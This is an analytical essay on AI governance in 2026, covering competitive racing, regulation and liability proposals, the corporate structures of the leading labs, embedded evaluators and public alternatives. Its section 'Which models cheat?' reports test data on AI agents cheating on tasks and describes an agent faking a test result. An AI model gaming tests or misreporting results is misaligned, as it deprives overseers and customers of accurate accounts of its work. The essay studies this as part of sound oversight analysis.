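On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories did not call for a slowdown now, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

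Axios describes AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each gain 8 if both slowed down and 5 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 10 and the other 2. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 5 each instead of 8.

The real situation may be less hopeless. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused its own model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to pace development so that society could adapt. A company that fears its own model has a private reason to stop. If the danger lowered the payoff from racing alone to 7, each company would prefer to slow down as long as it was sure the other was doing the same. They would then need a reliable way to check on each other more than they would need punishments.

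Amodei's September essay also blames competition, warning of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress introduce mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

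Waiting that long would be costly for a company acting alone, because models lose market share so quickly. A law that made all American companies wait would largely remove that disadvantage against American competitors, but not against companies abroad.

### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry, or some of its firms, shapes the rules for its own benefit.

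There are good reasons to take the charge seriously. If testing and paperwork cost every AI company £10 million a year, a company with sales of £10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with sales of £50 million would spend 20%. Large companies could also use a slowdown to reduce competition. Zhang and Zhang simulated a cartel of AI companies and found that it would release new models less often than would be best for society.

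But a rule can benefit both the public and the companies that ask for it. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and those limits are helping the ozone layer recover. Amodei's plan would let the government block Anthropic's own training. The charge would be stronger if the final rules applied to small companies whose models posed little danger, or if they left the largest companies to judge their own safety.

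### Making developers liable

Lawmakers have drafted a more direct way to make companies pay for harm. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could recover its losses from the developer even without a contract between them.

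Liability to third parties matters more than liability to customers. Tsoy finds that the results change little if the provider, rather than the firms that use its model, is liable for accidents. Unlike those firms, third parties have no dealings with the provider, so their losses remain an externality unless the law gives them a claim.

Shavell's limit would still apply, since a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and these measures could take effect before any harm occurs. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the 16 months that Zhang and Zhang found a typical AI model stays in service.

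## Does a public mission change how an AI company behaves?

Until Congress passes such a law, much depends on what AI companies choose to do. The three leading companies all say they work for humanity. Lévesque points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", OpenAI's charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Anthropic's legal purpose mentions "the long-term benefit of humanity". These promises are nearly the same, but the companies differ in who can hold them to what they promised.

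### Three legal forms

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a conventional corporation. Shareholders elect Alphabet's directors, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's mission is not in Alphabet's charter, so nobody can sue to enforce it. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

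OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Non-profit status can reassure people who cannot check an organisation's work, but a non-profit has no shares to sell, and OpenAI soon needed far more money than donors would give. In 2019 it created a profit-making subsidiary, which it converted into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

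The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, obtained further commitments before allowing the restructuring. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and a foundation committee can stop a model's release. But the two boards had mostly the same members, so the foundation would largely have been supervising itself. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the company as "technically under the control of a nonprofit".

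Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but two separate groups choose its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of them, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

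| Company | Who can remove directors | Who can enforce the mission in court |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly its two founders | Nobody |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Some shareholders, and attorneys general through the foundation |
| Anthropic | The trust for most seats, the founders for the rest | Some shareholders |

The right to appoint most of a company's board may not produce a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes Anthropic's board in early October, when it had seven seats. The trust was entitled to fill four, but one had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break most ties.

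Delaware law also makes a public benefit corporation's duty hard to enforce. Only shareholders can sue over it, so users and people harmed by the company's AI cannot. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal stake in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

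### One share offering done, one postponed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to about $95 by the afternoon.

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety and alignment work (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expects to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

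Altman's explanation may be true, in which case OpenAI gave up easy money for its mission. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. O'Brien quotes an analyst who called June a "precarious moment" because OpenAI seemed to be losing customers to Google and Anthropic.

Going public makes a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission easier to enforce, because shareholders need a smaller stake to sue. Before listing, they must own at least 2% of the shares, which would cost $30 billion in a company worth $1.5 trillion. Few investors could afford that, but a small pension fund or a charity could buy the $2 million worth that is enough after listing.

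Going public also adds financial pressure, even though Anthropic's new shareholders cannot elect most of its directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. To raise another $80 billion by selling stock, Anthropic would have to sell about 840 million shares at $95 each, or twice as many if the price halved. So even directors who don't depend on shareholders' votes may avoid a decision that would sharply lower the share price.

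### Does the legal form hold companies to their missions?

A November 2026 study by Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared the three companies' structures with their conduct. She wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. She found that legal form alone does not make the companies keep their promises. In her view, all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any conflict in favour of financial interest.

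She attributes this to the cost of training and running AI models, which is so high that each company has to keep investors interested, whatever its charter says. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026), a summary of the study, predicts that share offerings will weaken the mission further. But it notes that listed companies face stricter disclosure rules and activist shareholders, both of which outsiders could use to hold companies to their promises.

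The best evidence for her conclusion comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board used its main power and fired Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without its staff and Microsoft's computers. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted a long way from its original commitments.

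Anthropic's structure formally gives its staff some of that power. Employees receive a special class of shares with voting rights only on certain matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left.

Companies with different legal forms have also abandoned similar promises. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024, while its non-profit board was still in charge. Google, which has a conventional board, dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year later.

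Lévesque's stronger claim, that money always wins, is harder to support, because a company that cared only about its mission might make many of the same choices. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unilaterally, which is how a profit-seeking company would behave. But if a lone pause would only let less careful rivals take the lead, a company devoted to humanity might also refuse to pause. To tell the two motives apart, one would need cases where the mission clearly required a large sacrifice and the company could have made it without handing the advantage to someone worse.

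The companies do not describe their structures as a guarantee. Anthropic calls its trust an "attempt to fine-tune" ordinary corporate governance. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped to design the trust, says the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted a board that could take that into account. OpenAI presents its IPO as compatible with its mission. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that when the company filed in June, Altman argued that AI should be widely distributed and not in the hands of a few companies or governments.

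### Who watches the mission's guardians?

The legal scholar Fried has the opposite worry to Lévesque's, that directors chosen to protect a mission answer to nobody. Shareholders can see when a company loses money, and in most companies they can replace the board. But no annual accounts show whether a company has served "the long-term benefit of humanity". One director could vote to release a powerful model because it would speed up medical research, another could vote to withhold it because it would help hackers, and both could truthfully say they were following the mission.

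Anthropic's trust is open to this objection. According to loops, its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and the trust's governing agreement was still unpublished in early October. Because the trustees hold no shares, they don't profit from cutting safety, but they also lose nothing if they choose directors badly. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for general governance but not one that specialises in AI safety.

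*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that people need ways to challenge a company's idea of the public interest, and that asking for their views is not enough. A company that consults citizens but interprets their answers itself still has the final say.

Fried and Lévesque could both be right. Mission directors might ignore the public in ordinary years and give way to investors and staff in a crisis, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. Publishing the trust's agreement and the reasons for its main decisions would help with the first problem but do little about the second, because investors and staff could still leave.

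### Which models cheat?

If a public mission made companies more careful, their AI models might behave better. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The results, which the Chinese financial news site East Money also reported, show how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Maker | Maker's legal form | Runs with cheating |
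|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a foundation | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Conventional corporation | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | Conventional corporation | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Conventional corporation | 62.8% |

The two public benefit corporations did best in the table, which at first sight suggests that a public mission helps. xAI, Grok's original maker, also started as a benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, before it became part of SpaceX.

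Google's two models differ by about 55 percentage points, while the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ by about 7. Legal form cannot explain the larger gap, because Google made both Gemini models. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a lower version number and belongs to a line that Google designs to be fast and cheap. Differences in size, age and training could easily explain the smaller gap too.

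With only three leading companies, even a perfect match between legal form and good behaviour would be weak evidence. Three companies can be ranked in six ways, so a predicted ranking would be right by luck one time in six. Anthropic has the most elaborate safeguards, so anyone who expected these to produce the most honest model would have ranked it first, but Claude cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's model.

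Paying customers also dislike cheating. A software firm whose agent fakes a test result will eventually find that the program doesn't work, and may switch to another supplier. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to stop its models from cheating, whatever its mission. A mission should make the most difference to harms that customers do not notice or do not mind, such as a model's usefulness to criminals.

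OpenAI's history is a better test, because the company has changed its legal form twice while keeping many of the same people. Researchers could compare the length of its pre-release testing, or how much it published about its models' dangers, before and after each change. But its models became far more powerful and its rivals far stronger over those years, so even this comparison could not isolate the effect of the legal form.

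### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside inspection reduces the need to know a company's motives. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

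A month later OpenAI described a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Inspection can change a company's choices without changing its motive. The firm in the earlier example could save £10 million by cutting safety and would lose £50 million if caught, but it had only a 20% chance of being caught, after twenty years. If evaluators raise that chance to 60% and shorten the delay to a year, the expected loss in today's money rises from £1.5 million to about £27 million. That is more than the firm would save, so even an owner who cares only about profit will keep the product safe.

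Outside evaluation works only if a bad report has consequences for the company. METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop it from releasing a model, and no law requires either company to keep its evaluators. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism. The agreed scope can leave out the most worrying project, and a delay can mean the report is published after the release it was meant to inform.

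Bank examiners have legal powers that AI evaluators lack, and even they can fail. Federal Reserve examiners identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in March 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them in time. AI evaluators therefore need someone who will act on what they find. That could be a regulator, an insurer or a large customer.

The companies have proposed their own industry body. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The body would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers. That authority can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, but it has legal backing and a government agency supervises it. An AI body without similar backing could do little to a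 member that chose to leave.

### Should AI be taken out of profit-seeking hands?

Some critics think none of these arrangements solves the main problem. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that research on AI should be "decoupled from the profit motive". They suggest that the main AI laboratories could become non-profits with collective ownership, that governments could nationalise them, or that countries could develop AI together in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

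O'Neill and colleagues argue that companies competing for profit have a reason to neglect safety, and that an economy aimed at endless growth may produce AI that pursues growth at people's expense. They would prefer AI that helps to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. They also favour caps on the energy and computing power that AI uses, and specialised tools over agents that act by themselves.

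The point about competition is strong, since even executives at these companies complain about the race. The second part is weaker, because companies do not train their models to maximise economic growth. Models cheat on tests largely because training rewards high scores, and a non-profit that trained its models the same way would see the same cheating. Changing who owns a laboratory would help only if the new owners trained its models differently or took longer to test them.

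Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, count mixing up facts and falling for simple tricks as technical problems with AI. They treat who gains from AI, who pays for its electricity and whether publishers get paid for their work as questions about economic incentives. For example, an AI assistant could give a doctor more time to listen to each patient, or the managers of her practice could use the same software to give her five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues.

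This distinction is useful, but many problems fit both categories. Sanders and Schneier treat flattery by chatbots as a technical problem, but also say developers choose to train models that please users. The doctor's case also depends on more than profit. A public health service with a long waiting list might ask each doctor to see many more patients, and some of those patients would be glad of it.

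Chinese and Swiss models have been offered as examples of AI from other economic systems. Chinese developers give away smaller, cheaper models, but profit-seeking companies such as Alibaba made many of them, so they are poor evidence of how AI develops without a profit motive. Swiss public institutions built a model called Apertus using properly licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower. Apertus shows that a public body can build a language model without seeking a profit, but it is much less capable than the best commercial models.

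### The record of state-run development

Governments have produced important technologies without seeking a profit, and public research seems to spread its benefits further than company research. But deciding which products to build, and building them well, is a different task. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to create "fifth-generation" computers for AI. The project spent about $400 million and trained many researchers, but ordinary commercial machines overtook its specialised hardware, and few customers wanted the results. Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers, and their computer industry remained years behind.

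The usual explanation is that planners cannot gather and process enough information. O'Neill and colleagues reply that advanced AI might remove this limit. Faster calculation would help, but planners also need accurate information. A factory manager who wants an easy target has a reason to understate what the factory can produce, and a better computer would still work from those false figures.

For AI, safety matters more than efficiency, and the safety record of state-run programmes is no more reassuring. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat until the 1990s. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators did not know that lowering the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, though Soviet specialists had discovered the flaw several years earlier. The state hid these dangers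 without a profit motive. It ran the programmes, regulated them and controlled the press, so no outsider could force it to disclose them.

Democracies can reduce that danger by separating the two roles. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it until Congress split it up in 1974. A nationalised AI laboratory would need a similar separation, which would be harder to maintain if the government also wanted the laboratory's models for spying or war.

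National ownership would not end competition between countries. The United States began the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and American aircraft dropped two of the bombs on Japanese cities that August.

An international laboratory would avoid a race among its own members. CERN has kept many countries working together since 1954, and in 1993 it gave away the software for the World Wide Web. But its members do not expect its particle research to help them win wars or markets, so they have little reason to keep the results to themselves. CERN is also small by the standards of AI. Its annual budget is less than $2 billion, and Anthropic's share offering alone raised enough to run it for more than forty years.
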